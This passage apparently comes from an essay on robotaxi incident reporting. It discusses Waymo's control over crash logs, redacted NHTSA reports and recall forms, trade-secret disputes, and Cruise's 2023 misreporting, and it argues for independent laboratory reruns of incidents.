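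This is nearly everything an engineer would want to read, but Waymo prepares it. The company renders the synchronised picture from the log and writes the explanation itself. The letter also requires the results of any simulations Waymo has run, but not the software itself or a chance to rerun an event with one thing changed. Such a rerun is the test that would show whether the stated cause is the real one.

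The public gets far less information than NHTSA, because a company that asks the agency for confidentiality supplies a redacted version for publication. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of Waymo's report on a collision with a bus in Austin, has the day and street names blanked out, which makes it hard to match with other evidence. Recall forms have a box headed "Description of the cause". Waymo left it empty for the school-bus recall, although it explained the mechanism elsewhere on the form. The box is also empty in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, on a flooded road, and contains only "NR" in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, on collisions with gates and chains.

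Companies argue that detailed records would reveal trade secrets. In 2022, Waymo sued California's Department of Motor Vehicles to keep parts of a permit application secret, including how its cars handle certain emergencies. It claimed that disclosure would help competitors and discourage companies from sharing information with regulators, and the judge sided with Waymo. The concern about trade secrets is reasonable, since a log of planned paths and forecasts reveals something about how the software works. Video from the cars also shows bystanders who never agreed to be filmed.

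The argument for giving regulators access to a company's data is that they can't evaluate an alleged defect without it. Cruise's conduct in 2023 strengthened this argument. Cruise staff showed officials a video of the San Francisco collision without pointing out that the taxi had dragged a woman, and connection problems interrupted the video in some of the meetings. California suspended the company's driverless permits the same month as the collision. Cruise later admitted that it had submitted a false report to NHTSA that left out the dragging.

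Protecting trade secrets from competitors doesn't require withholding the logs from an independent laboratory bound by the same secrecy. The laboratory could rerun Waymo's school-bus encounters with the old prediction method, or the Austin stop with a different answer from the agent, and publish only whether the car still drove past the bus.
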